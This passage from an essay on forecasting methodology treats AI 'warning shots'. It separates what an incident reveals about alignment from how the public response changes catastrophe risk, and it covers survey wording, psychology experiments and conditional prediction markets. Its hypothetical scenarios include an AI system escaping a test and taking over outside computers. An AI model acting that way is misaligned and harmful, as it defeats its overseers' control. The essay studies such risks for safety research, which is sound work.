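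Her account matches only the one-hour version of the question. In the ten-minute version, the concerned group's estimate rose to 37%, and seven of the eight who answered the question about a single disaster would have become more worried. Someone who read only her reply would think that concerned experts generally expect deadly warning shots to reduce the risk, but two of the three results point the other way.

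Her explanation for the fall is plausible, and she may have had participants' comments in mind. But Rosenberg and colleagues' four reasons for lower risk concern the question about dangerous abilities, and galvanising people is only one of them. Aldred asked the right question, but neither study collected the numbers needed to answer it.

### Supposing that the response fails

The superforecasters' largest relative risk, 23.2, came from the question in which AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual. This question specifies the response, so it largely excludes the possibility that a warning shot reduces risk by alarming people into acting.

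In the worked model, the probability of catastrophe is 0.2625, a relative risk of 1.36, if forecasters suppose only that a warning shot has happened. If they also suppose that the response is weak, the probability rises to 0.35, a relative risk of 1.81. The shot reveals the same thing about alignment in both cases, but in the second the response no longer offsets any of the resulting increase in risk.

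The 0.35 is slightly higher than the 0.3325 that the model gives for worlds with a shot in which people respond only as they would have without one. The gap arises because the 0.3325 includes the 10% chance of a strong response that exists even without a shot, while the 0.35 assumes a weak response. In reality the gap could be much larger, because a government's failure to do anything useful after AI kills a great many people would be alarming evidence about its institutions. The model omits this evidence because it makes the response depend only on whether a shot occurred.

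This probably helps explain why the figure is so high for superforecasters in particular. Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration tended to argue that AI was unlikely to do much harm by 2030 and that society would respond well if it started to. They would be wrong about both in the question's scenario of mass deaths followed by an ineffectual response. Multiplying their average estimate by the relative risk of 23.2 still gives only about 6%, so most of their doubt about extinction must rest on something else, such as how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone.

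The 13.4 for administrative power and the 23.2 come from questions about different events with deadlines twenty years apart, so the difference between them doesn't measure the value of a good response. To measure that, forecasters would also have to give an estimate for the same deaths followed by an effective response.

### Why the most informative questions may not be the most important

Both studies ranked their questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her estimate of catastrophe. Large updates count for more, but so do likely events. For a warning shot, the formula is:

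VOI = P(W) × K(P(U given W), P(U)) + P(no W) × K(P(U given no W), P(U))

Here K measures how far a new probability p has moved from an old one q:

K(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise, whichever way the estimate moved. Because most people would find the raw numbers hard to interpret, the researchers also express them as a percentage of the value of being told whether catastrophe will happen.

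In the worked model, learning whether a shot occurs is worth about 1.7% of that maximum. In the version where the evidential and causal effects cancel, it is worth nothing, because the probability of catastrophe is 0.1495 whether or not a shot occurs. Yet causing a shot in that version would cut the risk from 0.21 to 0.10. A researcher looking for informative questions would therefore discard this one, even though a policymaker looking for ways to reduce risk would rank it first.

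For the concerned participants, the escalating disasters had a median value of about 0.2% of the maximum in both versions, partly because they thought the disasters unlikely. Opposing effects may have lowered the value further, but the ranking can't show whether they did.

McCaslin and colleagues used quick value-of-information estimates to help reduce their 75 questions to thirteen. Superforecasters spent about a minute on each question in this first round, which is barely enough time to picture the event and too little to work out how Congress would respond. As a check, the researchers also kept two randomly chosen questions that had scored poorly. One of these, on AI systems that make purchases autonomously, later ranked second among the experts' questions for 2030. So the first round may well have eliminated other good questions, including some about warning shots.

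### The link that nobody estimated

The adversarial collaboration did ask about responses as separate events. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe was 9% if an enforced international agreement paused AI development for at least six months by 2030, and about 22% otherwise. The median was 18% if the US government adopted at least five of twelve policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, and 28% if it didn't. All eleven concerned participants would have become less worried if the government adopted at least five of these policies.

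These estimates also mix evidence and causation. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, new rules might reduce risk and still be a bad sign, because governments might have passed them only after AI had become alarming. They might also be a good sign, because a government that can pass sensible rules can probably act sensibly in other ways. The concerned participants' estimates suggest that they expected the benefits and good signs to outweigh the bad signs.

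Neither the pause question nor the warning-shot questions measured how much more likely a warning shot would make a pause. Participants gave the probability of each event and the probability of catastrophe given each, but Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask them to suppose that several events had happened together. McCaslin and colleagues did ask superforecasters about combinations of four events, but not about what would happen after a shot if people responded well. The worked model's inputs include the probability of a strong response with and without a shot, and nobody can calculate the causal effect from the other numbers alone.

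How much a warning shot reduces the risk of catastrophe could depend heavily on how much it raises the probability of a pause. The concerned group's median probability for a pause was 5%. A rough calculation can start from the generous assumption that a pause causes the whole gap in risk, about 13 percentage points, between a world with a pause and one without. It also assumes that a warning shot changes the risk only by making a pause more likely. Raising the probability of a pause from 5% to 10% would then reduce the risk by about 0.6 percentage points, while raising it to 50% would reduce the risk by nearly 6 points. The 10% and 50% figures are invented, and a concerned participant could have believed either without changing any answers about the pause.

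## Questions that elicit each effect separately

Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration estimated how likely catastrophe would be after a warning shot, but nobody asked them how likely it would be if people ignored the warning shot. Subtracting one estimate from the other would show how much a forecaster expected the response to change the risk.

Researchers can get the missing number in several ways. They can ask for the beliefs behind a conditional estimate and calculate the number from them, or specify the response to the warning shot in the question. They can also separate the incident from its publicity, by distinguishing what happened from what people believe happened, or ask what would have followed if something had prevented the shot. The third approach is a new suggestion, while the others have precedents in published work. The sample wordings are new, and nobody has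 tried them on forecasters.

### Telling seeing from doing

These questions are useful only if people can distinguish what an event reveals from what it causes. Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005), in *Seeing Versus Doing*, tested this on students at the University of Göttingen. In one experiment, 48 students read about three invented substances in the blood of chimpanzees. Half learned that one substance, pixin, raises the levels of the other two, sonin and xanthan. They looked through records of 20 chimpanzees in which the three levels mostly rose and fell together. Then they imagined 20 new chimpanzees and estimated how many would have high xanthan.

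Pixin is a common cause here, like alignment difficulty. A chimpanzee found to have high sonin probably has high pixin, and so high xanthan too. If someone raises the sonin artificially, that says nothing about pixin. These were the right answers and the students' averages, out of 20:

| | Right answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sonin found high | 16 | 14.8 |
| Sonin raised artificially | 10 | 9.0 |
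| Sonin found normal | 4 | 3.3 |
| Sonin lowered artificially | 10 | 6.3 |

The students had never seen a chimpanzee whose sonin someone had changed, yet they got the second row nearly right. The other half of the students saw the same 20 records but learned that sonin raises pixin, which raises xanthan. In that case raising sonin should also raise xanthan, and their average answers were 13.7 for finding sonin high and 14.0 for raising it, so the students weren't just giving lower answers to every question about an intervention.

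The last row is worrying because students who imagined someone lowering the sonin answered as if this were partly a sign of low pixin. Waldmann and Hagmayer found larger errors in an experiment with five substances. Fifty students each learned one of two diagrams, and the two groups averaged 4.8 and 3.6 when the right answer was again 10. Waldmann and Hagmayer suspect that some participants confused interventions with observations, and that others had trouble picturing what happens when a normal level falls. This matters for warning shots because some of the most useful questions require a forecaster to imagine removing a shot.

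Better wording seems to help people separate the two effects. Sloman and Lagnado (2002), in *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, told 78 students at Brown University that in every rocketship, component A causes component B to operate. 68% said that A would still operate if B "were not operating", and 89% said so if B "were prevented from operating". The first wording allows the reading that B stopped because A had failed, and the second makes that reading much less natural.

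The wording of the links also affects people's answers. In an earlier experiment with 238 students, Sloman and Lagnado described four events and asked whether an initial cause would still have occurred if one of its effects had not. When the links were worded "A causes B", 79% said yes, compared with only 36% when they were worded "if A then B". A researcher should therefore explain the diagram in causal language before asking anything about it.

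This is decent but not conclusive evidence that people can answer the right question if someone asks it clearly. Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann (2009), in *Causal Explanations in Counterfactual Reasoning*, say the experimental support is mixed for the strong version of the idea, which is that people ignore an effect's usual causes when they imagine the effect changed. The students also had no opinions about pixin, whereas forecasters have strong opinions about AI and don't agree on the diagram.

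### When an event is both a symptom and a protection

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised a problem that resembles the warning-shot case more closely, described in *Stat 110 Ch 2, Ex 14* (2020), a blog post that works through a textbook exercise. Peter might install a burglar alarm before the end of next year, and burglars might break into his home in the same period. Is he more likely to install an alarm if there is a burglary or if there isn't? Is a burglary more likely if he installs an alarm or if he doesn't?

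Of 162 people, 131 said that a burglary makes an alarm more likely and that an alarm makes a burglary less likely. These answers can't both be right, though each sounds sensible. If homes that had a burglary are more likely to have an alarm, then homes with an alarm are more likely to have had a burglary. In an invented example of 100 homes, burglars break into 10, and 6 of those owners then install an alarm, compared with 9 of the other 90. Of the 15 homes with an alarm, 6 (40%) had a burglary, compared with 4 of the 85 homes without one (under 5%).

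The post suggests that many people pictured the alarm already on the wall when the burglar arrived, so they answered a question about what alarms do instead of what an alarm would indicate. *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments* (Burns and Pearl, 1980) summarises Tversky and Kahneman's wider finding that when information has both causal and diagnostic implications, the causal ones dominate people's judgments.

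A warning shot both reveals information about the risk and changes it, so forecasters may give too much weight to the response and report a P(U given W) that is too low. In the worked model, someone who read the question as purely causal would answer 0.1725 instead of 0.2625. It is hard to guess how strong this bias is for AI, because everybody knows what burglar alarms are for, but people think of a warning shot's benefits only if they think about politics. The concerned participants' ten-minute estimates in 2023 went up after imagined disasters, which would be unexpected if the causal reading dominated.

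### Asking for the parts

The most thorough approach never asks a forecaster to separate the effects. It asks for the model's inputs:

> How likely is it that alignment is hard? How likely is a warning shot by 2030 if alignment is hard, and how likely is one if it is easy? How likely is a strong response within three years of a shot, and how likely is one over the same period without a shot? How likely is catastrophe by 2100 under each of the four combinations of hard or easy alignment and a weak or strong response?

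With the model's illustrative inputs, these nine numbers yield an evidential effect of +0.178, a causal effect of −0.070 in worlds with a shot, and an implied P(U given W) of 0.2625. The researcher compares this implied probability with the forecaster's direct answer. If the forecaster said 0.33, she probably forgot that people would react to the shot.

A practical advantage of this approach is that some of its parts can be checked fairly soon. By 2033, people will know whether a warning shot occurred by 2030 and whether a strong response followed.

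Agreement between the implied and direct answers is less reassuring than it seems. If the forecaster put the chance of a strong response after a shot at 0.3 instead of 0.5, her implied P(U given W) would rise only from 0.2625 to 0.2975, while the causal effect would halve. A direct answer of 0.28 would be close to both figures. A second forecaster might think that responses are useless and that a shot is only 1.34 times as likely if alignment is hard. Her implied figure would also be 0.2625, even though the two forecasters disagree about how much a shot reveals and whether responses help, both of which matter to a legislator. Their overall probabilities of catastrophe are 0.193 and 0.23, so checking P(U) as well would help to tell them apart.

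"Hard" also needs a definition. Alignment difficulty has to be something already settled when the warning shot occurs, such as whether the methods developers use today would keep working on much more capable systems. McCaslin and colleagues ask whether by 2070 there will be no artificial general intelligence that does well on alignment tests and that surveyed experts consider aligned. Their question is unsuitable because the answer depends partly on the response to the shot, and a strong response might bring such a system about.

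Burns and Pearl tested whether breaking an estimate into parts makes it more accurate. They asked 107 undergraduates yes-or-no questions about themselves, in pairs where one condition might cause the other, such as having a blue-eyed mother and having blue eyes. Then 58 graduate students, paid according to their accuracy, estimated the proportions. For each pair, a student estimated either how common the cause was and how often the effect went with it, or how common the effect was and how often the cause went with it. Burns and Pearl used Bayes' theorem to convert each set of estimates into the other kind, then compared the direct and converted estimates with the true figures from the undergraduates' answers.

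The calculated estimates were about as accurate as the direct ones. The difference was statistically significant in only nine comparisons, and the calculated estimate was more accurate in five of them. Burns and Pearl concluded that breaking a question up at the expense of simplicity can make the answer worse. They also mention an earlier study by Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, in which breaking up almanac-style questions helped most when people knew practically nothing about the subject. People forecasting AI catastrophe are in roughly that position. But the parts have to be easier to judge than the whole, and the chance of catastrophe if alignment is hard and the response is strong isn't obviously easier to judge than the overall chance.

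People who reason from a cause to its effect tend to forget the effect's other causes. *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference* describes experiments by Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman in which this made predictions too low. In one experiment, people told that a newspaper had endorsed a single Republican candidate were less willing to bet on the party winning the House in 2010 than people told nothing. The endorsement was weak evidence for a win, but it apparently made people overlook stronger reasons to expect one.

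The same mistake could make a forecaster update in the wrong direction after a warning shot. Suppose careless testing and other causes would produce a shot with probability 0.6 whether alignment is easy or hard, and hard alignment would independently cause one with probability 0.5. The probability of a shot if alignment is hard is then 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.8. A forecaster who thinks only about misaligned AI will say 0.5. Because this is below 0.6, a shot will lower her probability of hard alignment from 0.4 to 0.36, when it should raise it to 0.47.

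People seem to make this mistake much less when they reason from effect to cause. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* reports this pattern among medical professionals thinking about mental illness and in two studies of undergraduates, and suggests that asking the diagnostic question can reduce the bias. So the researcher should also ask, "If a warning shot occurs, how likely is it that alignment is hard?" In the worked model the answer should be 0.667. Burns and Pearl found neither direction generally more accurate, so a large mismatch between the two answers is a reason to discuss other causes of warning shots with the forecaster, but doesn't prove either answer right.

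### Fixing the response in the question

A quicker approach puts the response into the supposition:

> Suppose a warning shot occurs by 2030, but developers, governments and the public then act as they would have without it. How likely is catastrophe by 2100?

In the worked model, the answer is 0.3325. The causal effect is the ordinary conditional estimate minus this answer, or 0.2625 − 0.3325 = −0.070. The evidential effect is this answer minus the estimate for worlds without a shot, or 0.3325 − 0.154 = 0.1785.

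The closest precedent is McCaslin and colleagues' question about large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response. It was the most informative question their superforecasters rated, at 6.3% of the maximum value of information. But forecasters answering it assume that the response fails, whereas under the wording above they assume that the warning shot doesn't change what people would have done anyway.

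A shorter version, "a shot occurs and policy stays as it was", doesn't make this distinction. One forecaster might take it to mean that no new laws pass, and another that policy continues on its existing course. In the model, these readings give 0.35 and 0.3325, a difference too small to matter. If governments had a 0.4 chance of responding strongly even without a shot, the figures would be 0.35 and 0.28. The US government was active on AI well before the Hugging Face break-in, so a realistic baseline could be noticeably higher than the model's 0.1.

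A more serious problem is that a weak response is evidence about the institutions. Suppose institutions are equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and that competent ones respond strongly to 90% of shots and incompetent ones to 10%, so the average chance of a strong response is still the model's 0.5. Suppose also that after a shot with a weak response, the probability of catastrophe is 0.28 under competent institutions and 0.42 under incompetent ones, which averages 0.35. A forecaster who hears that the response was weak should become 90% sure that the institutions are incompetent. Her answer will then be 0.406, and the extra 0.056 comes from what she learned about institutions rather than from what the shot revealed about AI.

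Giving the inaction an unrelated cause should reduce this problem, just as "prevented" did for the rocketship. The question might say that the news broke on the first day of an unrelated war and that nobody ever returned to it. No such cause is perfect, since a war could also affect AI development. A forecaster may also find the story so implausible that she imagines a very strange world, which makes her estimate less relevant to the real one.

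### A secret incident and a false report

Separating an incident from its publicity avoids the need for a failed response. It takes a pair of questions:

> Suppose a source you trust completely tells you that an AI system escaped from a test last month and took over outside computers. Nobody else knows or ever will. How likely is catastrophe by 2100? Suppose instead that everyone except you believes this happened. You know that it didn't, and that no comparable incident has occurred. How likely is catastrophe by 2100?

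The secret incident can change the forecaster's beliefs but nobody's behaviour. The false report changes everybody's behaviour but gives her no evidence about AI. Together with the ordinary cases, they fill a table for the worked model:

| | Public unaware | Public believes there was a shot |
|---|---|---|
| Real incident | 0.3325 | 0.2625 |
| No incident | 0.154 | 0.122 |

Moving along a row of the table shows the effect of the response, and moving up a column shows how the evidence changes the estimate. A false report lowers the estimate from 0.154 to 0.122. This change of −0.0325 is the causal effect of the response in worlds without a warning shot, while the effect in worlds with one is −0.070. Adding the effect of a false report to the effect of a secret incident (+0.178) therefore doesn't give the observed gap of +0.108. To get that gap, a researcher has to add the changes along a path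 through the table, for example from no incident to a secret one (+0.178) and then to a public one (−0.070).

The second question has to include the condition that no comparable incident has occurred. If the forecaster knows only that this report is false, a real warning shot might still occur. She then starts from the overall estimate of 0.193, and the false report lowers it to 0.1725, the same figure as for causing a shot.

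The top row is directly useful for disclosure policy, since it compares a secret incident with the same incident made public.

Keeping the incident secret in the question creates two difficulties. The developer's staff would normally know about the incident and might quietly fix the problem, so the question has to stipulate that they don't know, even though that is hard to believe. Otherwise, the forecaster's estimate will include some of the effect of their response. She may also wonder how an AI could take over outside computers without anyone noticing, and conclude that monitoring is terrible.

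The false report has the opposite weakness, because hoaxes get exposed. A forecaster who expects exposure will imagine a backlash in which people stop believing real warnings, and may decide that the report raises the risk. That would be a sensible answer to a question about a planned hoax, but it wouldn't measure how people respond to a warning shot they still believe was real.

### Asking what would have happened without the shot

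The most direct way to measure what a shot changed is to ask for the counterfactual:

> A warning shot has occurred. Taking into account what it shows about AI, how likely is catastrophe by 2100? Suppose instead that an unrelated power cut had prevented the incident just before it began, and that nobody ever learned how close it came. The AI systems are the same in both cases. How likely would catastrophe by 2100 have been?

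In the worked model, the answers are 0.2625 with the shot and 0.3325 without it, so the shot lowered the risk by 0.070. The questions put Pearl's three-step method into plain English. The forecaster learns from the shot, supposes it hadn't happened, and estimates the risk again using what she learned.

When the forecaster imagines that the shot didn't happen, she may not manage to keep what it taught her. In the chimpanzee experiments, people found it hardest to imagine an event away without also changing their beliefs about its causes. If she forgot everything the shot had taught her, she would give 0.154, the figure for worlds where no shot occurs. If she forgot half of it, she would give about 0.24 and conclude that the shot had slightly raised the risk of catastrophe, when by her own beliefs it had lowered it. The question therefore includes a power cut and specifies that the AI systems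 are the same.

Another weakness is that the model includes only whether any warning shot occurs, but there can be more than one. If a power cut had stopped the Hugging Face break-in, a different incident might have alarmed people by September. The effect of a single incident could then be little more than starting the response a few months earlier. A question about one incident should specify whether to imagine the later ones as well.

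One of the replies to Nate Soares's 2022 essay on warning shots contains a real attempt at a counterfactual estimate. It supposes that doom is the default without any warning shots, and asks how likely it is that one or more shots would tip the outcome to a flourishing future. The writer, who stressed that the numbers were quick and very rough, multiplied four of them:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
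| At least one warning shot happens | 75% |
| The AI alignment and effective altruism communities have a good plan for reacting | 50% |
| They have enough influence to get the plan carried out | 35% |
| The plan makes the difference between doom and a flourishing future | 5% |

The four probabilities multiply to 0.66%, which the writer thought might sound low but was high for something that could make a difference to AI risk. The last step lowers the estimate most. Even if the other three were certain, the estimate would be only 5%, because the writer considers the problem very hard to shift whatever anyone does.

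The comparable figure in the worked model is much higher, at 11.5%. Catastrophe would occur in 2,185 of the 10,000 worlds if there were no shots, and the responses to shots prevent it in 252 of those. The model assumes that half of all shots lead to a strong response, which halves the risk. This is very optimistic by the writer's standards.

The estimate is a good template because it breaks the effect into steps that people can debate separately. It also covers only the causal effect. The writer says a warning shot can be useful without accurately representing the alignment community's fears, as long as it scares people and somebody has a plan. Such an incident would have a causal effect but hardly any evidential effect.

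Only the last step explicitly supposes that doom is the default, but the others should too. In the worked model, a shot occurs in 36% of all worlds but in 55% of those where catastrophe would happen without one. The chance of influence might instead be lower in those worlds, since sensible people probably struggle to get a hearing in a world heading for doom. The steps also leave out anything that companies or governments would do without a plan from the alignment community, which may include much of what happened after the Hugging Face break-in.

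Finally, the estimate can't be negative because it assumes that doom is the default, so it includes the worlds that a warning shot saves but not those it ruins, for example by speeding up a race. Estimating the net effect also requires asking how likely warning shots are to lead to doom if things would have gone well without them. If, for illustration, the probability of doom without warning shots is 50%, the writer's 0.66% chance that they avert it lowers the overall risk by 0.33 percentage points. A 0.66% chance that they ruin a world that would have gone well would cancel that reduction.

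### Building the diagram with experts

Asking for the component probabilities means building a small Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each item given its direct causes. McCaslin and colleagues call their conditional trees "simplified Bayesian networks". Their method took so much work that they recommend shorter interviews for future studies, with only one or two events turned into precise questions, and perhaps using language models to help with the interviewing.

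They also asked experts to name only events with at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases conditional on an earlier event in the tree. This threshold is sensible for finding informative questions, but for warning shots it would exclude rare and severe incidents, which may be the ones most likely to provoke a strong response.

*Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference* breaks a causal judgment into steps that can serve as a checklist: thinking of the relevant factors, deciding how strong each one is, allowing for those whose state is unknown, and combining everything. People leave out factors at the first step, and may ignore some even when shown a diagram of them. They also make mistakes when combining them. In the paper's third experiment, people's judgments came close to the correct values once they were told whether the other causes were present or absent.

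For warning shots, this suggests drawing the causal arrows before discussing any numbers, and asking the expert what else could make both a shot and a catastrophe more or less likely. If the expert doesn't mention capability or the quality of institutions, the interviewer should raise them. Where possible, questions should specify the state of the other causes, for example that the developer had switched off its safeguards. A computer can then combine the expert's answers.

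The number of questions grows quickly with the number of causes. If hard alignment, careless testing and deliberate misuse can each cause a shot, a full table needs a probability for each of the eight combinations. A common shortcut, the noisy-OR, assumes that each cause has an independent chance of producing the effect. The expert then gives one number for each cause and one for everything else, four in all, and the formula from the careless-testing example supplies the rest. The shortcut fails if the causes interact. For instance, missing safeguards may do far more harm when alignment is hard than when it is easy.

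Experts also differ in which direction of conditional probability they find natural to judge. Burns and Pearl mention that one early medical program, MYCIN, needed doctors to judge how likely a disease was given the symptoms, while another, MEDAS, needed them to judge how likely the symptoms were given the disease. A safety researcher who investigates incidents may find it easier to say what an escape implies about alignment than how often misaligned systems escape. Either answer is enough, because Bayes' theorem converts one into the other once she has also estimated the probability that alignment is hard and the probability of a warning shot.

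### A short protocol

A researcher with an hour of a forecaster's time could proceed as follows.

1. **Agree on definitions.** Write down what counts as a warning shot, a strong response and a catastrophe, with dates. Define alignment difficulty so that nothing people do after the shot can change it.
2. **Get the direct answers first.** Ask for P(U), P(W) and P(U given W) before drawing any diagram, so that the forecaster can't work backwards from the parts. She shouldn't have seen other people's numbers. The writer who replied to Soares took the same precaution.
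3. **Draw the diagram and ask for the parts.** Include both the chance of a shot if alignment is hard and the chance that alignment is hard after a shot.
4. **Ask about a prevented shot.** Use an explicit outside cause such as the power cut. In a group, give half the forecasters this question before the direct ones, since the order may affect the answers. Waldmann and Hagmayer varied the order of their questions for this reason.
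5. **Collect written reasons.** For each one, ask whether it would still hold if nobody else had ever heard of the incident. "The tests must be working" would, so it belongs to the evidence. "Congress would finally act" would not, so it belongs to the response.
6. **Check the numbers against each other.** Calculate P(U), P(U given W) and the risk with the shot prevented from the parts, and show the forecaster any that differ noticeably from what she said.

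With the beliefs in the worked model, the calculated figures in the last step are 0.193, 0.2625 and 0.3325. If the forecaster's direct answer for P(U given W) was 0.33, the researcher should ask what she imagined governments doing after the shot. If she left them out, her direct answer should change. Or she may think they would do nothing useful, in which case the mistake is in her 0.5 for a strong response, or in the assumption that such a response halves the risk. The researcher should let her revise whichever number she trusts less, and should publish the original answers alongside the revised ones. The researcher shouldn't average 0.33 and 0.2625, because the average would describe neither belief.

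## Why conditional prediction markets do not isolate the causal effect

Traders in a prediction market can lose money by misreading a question, while survey forecasters lose nothing. For that reason, a market might seem a good way to estimate what a warning shot would change. The usual format is a conditional market, in which a trader buys a contract for, say, 26 cents. If a warning shot occurs by the deadline, the contract pays $1 if catastrophe follows and nothing if it doesn't. If no shot occurs, the trader gets the 26 cents back.

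Because of the refund, only worlds with a shot affect anyone's profit. In the worked model, which uses invented inputs, a shot occurs in 3,600 of the 10,000 worlds, and 945 of those end in catastrophe. Buying one contract in every world at $0.2625 would cost $945 after refunds and pay $945, so the fair price is 0.2625, which is P(U given W), the observational figure. At a price of 0.1725, the probability of catastrophe if something caused the shot, the same purchases would cost $621 and still pay $945. Traders would therefore keep buying until the price reached 0.2625, even if they all knew the causal figure.

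Using different contracts doesn't solve this problem. In *Conditional Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson builds a conditional price without refunds by comparing two ordinary contracts. In the worked model, a contract that pays $1 if a warning shot occurs would cost 36 cents, and one that pays $1 if a warning shot occurs and catastrophe follows would cost 9.45 cents. Dividing the second price by the first gives 0.2625 again. Fees, thin trading and manipulation can all push real prices away from this figure, so a conditional market can at best give P(U given W).

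### Betting on a trick coin

In 2022 dynomight argued that conditional markets have the same weakness as observational studies. Suppose traders think carbon emissions are more likely to rise if a climate treaty becomes law than if it doesn't. They may expect the treaty to backfire, or they may expect it to do nothing and think voters will demand it only after rising emissions have changed the climate in frightening ways.

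Letting the market make the decision doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson quotes dynomight's account of a thought experiment that Bolton Bailey turned into a real market. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Everyone learns which way coin B lands a day before trading closes. The organiser then flips the coin with the higher price and pays $1 per contract if it lands heads. Traders in the other coin get refunds.

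Before the announcement, a buyer of B can reason as follows:

1. If B always lands heads, its price will jump, the organiser will flip it, and the contract will pay $1.
2. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip A instead, and the buyer will get a refund.
3. So buying B at any price below $1 is almost free of risk.

Traders bid B far above A, although they all knew A was more likely to land heads. The prices were correct by the close, because by then everyone knew what B was. Dynomight therefore proposed a version in which the error can last. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the market settles immediately. If it is 2, the organiser reveals what B is, and on any other number nothing happens.

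Settlement is now equally likely to come before or after the revelation. If B starts with the higher price, bets on B stand if settlement comes first, or if the revelation comes first and shows that B always lands heads. The bets therefore stand in 79.5% of all cases and pay out in 59% of all cases, so the fair price is 0.59 / 0.795, or 74 cents. In the half of cases where settlement comes first, the organiser flips B because of that price, even though A would have been a slightly better choice.

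### Hanson's reply

Hanson has promoted conditional markets as a guide to decisions since 1999, under the name "futarchy" when governments use them. He agrees that the prices in both coin examples are badly biased, and he blames the use of information that comes out after traders set the price but before the decision is made. He advises decision makers to avoid this by announcing when they will decide and letting people with inside information trade. If the timing is uncertain, they can hold a new market before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. In *Decision Selection Bias*, on Overcoming Bias, he adds that conditional and causal estimates differ only if the decision uses information that is not reflected in the prices.

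*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that this bias is not easy to avoid. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square. The statue would do slight harm, but traders might expect the market to approve such a waste only if most of them privately thought the economy was strong. A contract on prosperity if the statue is approved would then be worth more than one on prosperity if it is rejected, so the statue would be built. The essay concedes that the bias shrinks when traders are already well informed about the economy.

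Its real-world evidence is weaker. Ford ran internal markets on whether car features would interest customers, conditional on the company testing them. Features with low prices did even worse than those prices implied. Perhaps traders assumed that any feature Ford chose to test must have some merit. But Ford may have cancelled some of these bets instead of settling them at zero, which would explain the result equally well.

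Even if Hanson's reply is right about decisions, it doesn't apply to warning shots. The difficulty of alignment influences whether an accident happens, but no trader knows how hard alignment is, so prices always lack that information. There is no insider who could be invited to trade, and the date of an accident can't be announced in advance.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* offers a cleverer fix, for elections. In its example, Democratic policies lead to 3 points more growth than Republican ones, but an oil strike would help both the economy and the Republicans' chances of winning, so the conditional prices differ by only 1.4 points. The fix is to add a second pair of markets, where people bet on what the first pair's prices will be the day before the election. Everyone will know about the oil by then, so the second pair gives the correct 3 points.

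In the worked model, this would reproduce the adjustment formula. If everyone learned how hard alignment was just before a possible shot, the conditional price would move to 0.375 or 0.0375. Traders today would weight those prices by 0.4 and 0.6 and arrive at 0.1725. But nobody knows in advance when an accident will happen, and we can't expect everyone to learn how hard alignment is just before it does.

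### Deciding by lot

Both sides accept randomization as a remedy in principle. If chance alone determines whether the condition occurs, its occurrence carries no information about anything else, so the conditional price equals the causal one. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, traders get refunds and the decision maker may choose freely, including by following the prices. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and she decides by coin flip.

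*No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* takes this further, with 99.9% of markets ending in refunds and a random choice settling the other 0.1%. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the world.) Traders won't do research for a one-in-a-thousand chance of being paid, so a sponsor who would normally subsidise a market with $10,000 has to offer $10 million. By the post's estimate, an insurer could cover this for about $10,010. One reader suggests avoiding the need for an insurer by announcing a thousand markets and keeping one at random.

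In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that a market can reward honesty in general only if every option has some chance of being chosen, so the decision must involve some randomness. They give the example of a manager choosing between two developers. The market puts A's chance of finishing on time at 60% and B's at 80%, and an expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. She can earn money only by correcting A's price, and only if the manager hires A. She therefore has a reason to push B's price below 70% so that the manager hires A, even though B is the better choice. The simplest scheme in the paper scales up the payments for each option in proportion to how unlikely it was to be chosen.

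The bets must also stand only when a random draw decides whether a shot happens. Suppose a draw could somehow decide this in 5% of the worked model's worlds, but bets also stood after natural shots. The price would fall only from 0.2625 to about 0.256, still far above 0.1725.

Manipulation is harder to rule out. *Futarchy is parasitic* describes a bad contractor who props up the price of hiring him. Suppose a random draw decides 1% of cases and officials follow the price in 80% of the rest. He then gets the contract because of the price 79% of the time, but his bets stand only when the draw picks him, which happens 0.5% of the time. He could afford to risk nearly 160 times the value of the contract. As defenders reply, a larger subsidy would attract more traders to bet against him, but an AI company facing expensive regulation could also afford a lot of manipulation. *Futarchy is parasitic*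 also argues that prices stop estimating causal effects once officials act on them. That seems mistaken for this design, because traders get refunds whenever officials act on the price.

### What a lot could settle about warning shots

Nobody chooses whether an AI system will break out of a test, so nobody can promise to decide it at random. Readers of the EDT post raised two similar limits. Randomization works only with people who agree to take part, so someone worried that Apple might sue him can't use it to learn what a lawsuit would do. It also can't measure the effect of succeeding at something difficult, because it can determine only whether a person tries.

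People do choose whether and when to publish a test result. Suppose a testing group such as METR announced, before testing a new model, that if it found dangerous behaviour, it would decide at random whether to publish the finding at once or keep it secret. Traders could bet in advance on catastrophe given publication and on catastrophe given secrecy, with refunds if the test found nothing. Both prices would be conditional on the same alarming finding, so any difference between them would come from publicity. If such a finding has the same effects as a warning shot in the worked model, the prices would be 0.2625 with publication and 0.3325 with secrecy, and the difference of −0.070 is the causal effect.

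If companies' decisions to publish were not made by random draw, the gap between the forecasts with and without publication would also reflect why companies publish. For example, if they disclosed only the problems they had already fixed, publication would look safer than it is.

The design has practical problems. If the group normally published clean results immediately, people could infer a dangerous finding from its silence. Withholding such a finding for years would also be hard to defend. A delay of a few weeks might be acceptable, particularly if the group told the developer and the government immediately, but then the market would measure only the effect of telling everyone else slightly sooner.

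Some responses could also be decided by lottery. Congress won't decide the SAFE AI Act at random, but a regulator with too few inspectors might draw lots to choose which developer to inspect first. Traders could bet on whether that developer has a serious incident within a year. A single draw is enough because its purpose is to make the price reflect traders' causal beliefs, not to produce data.

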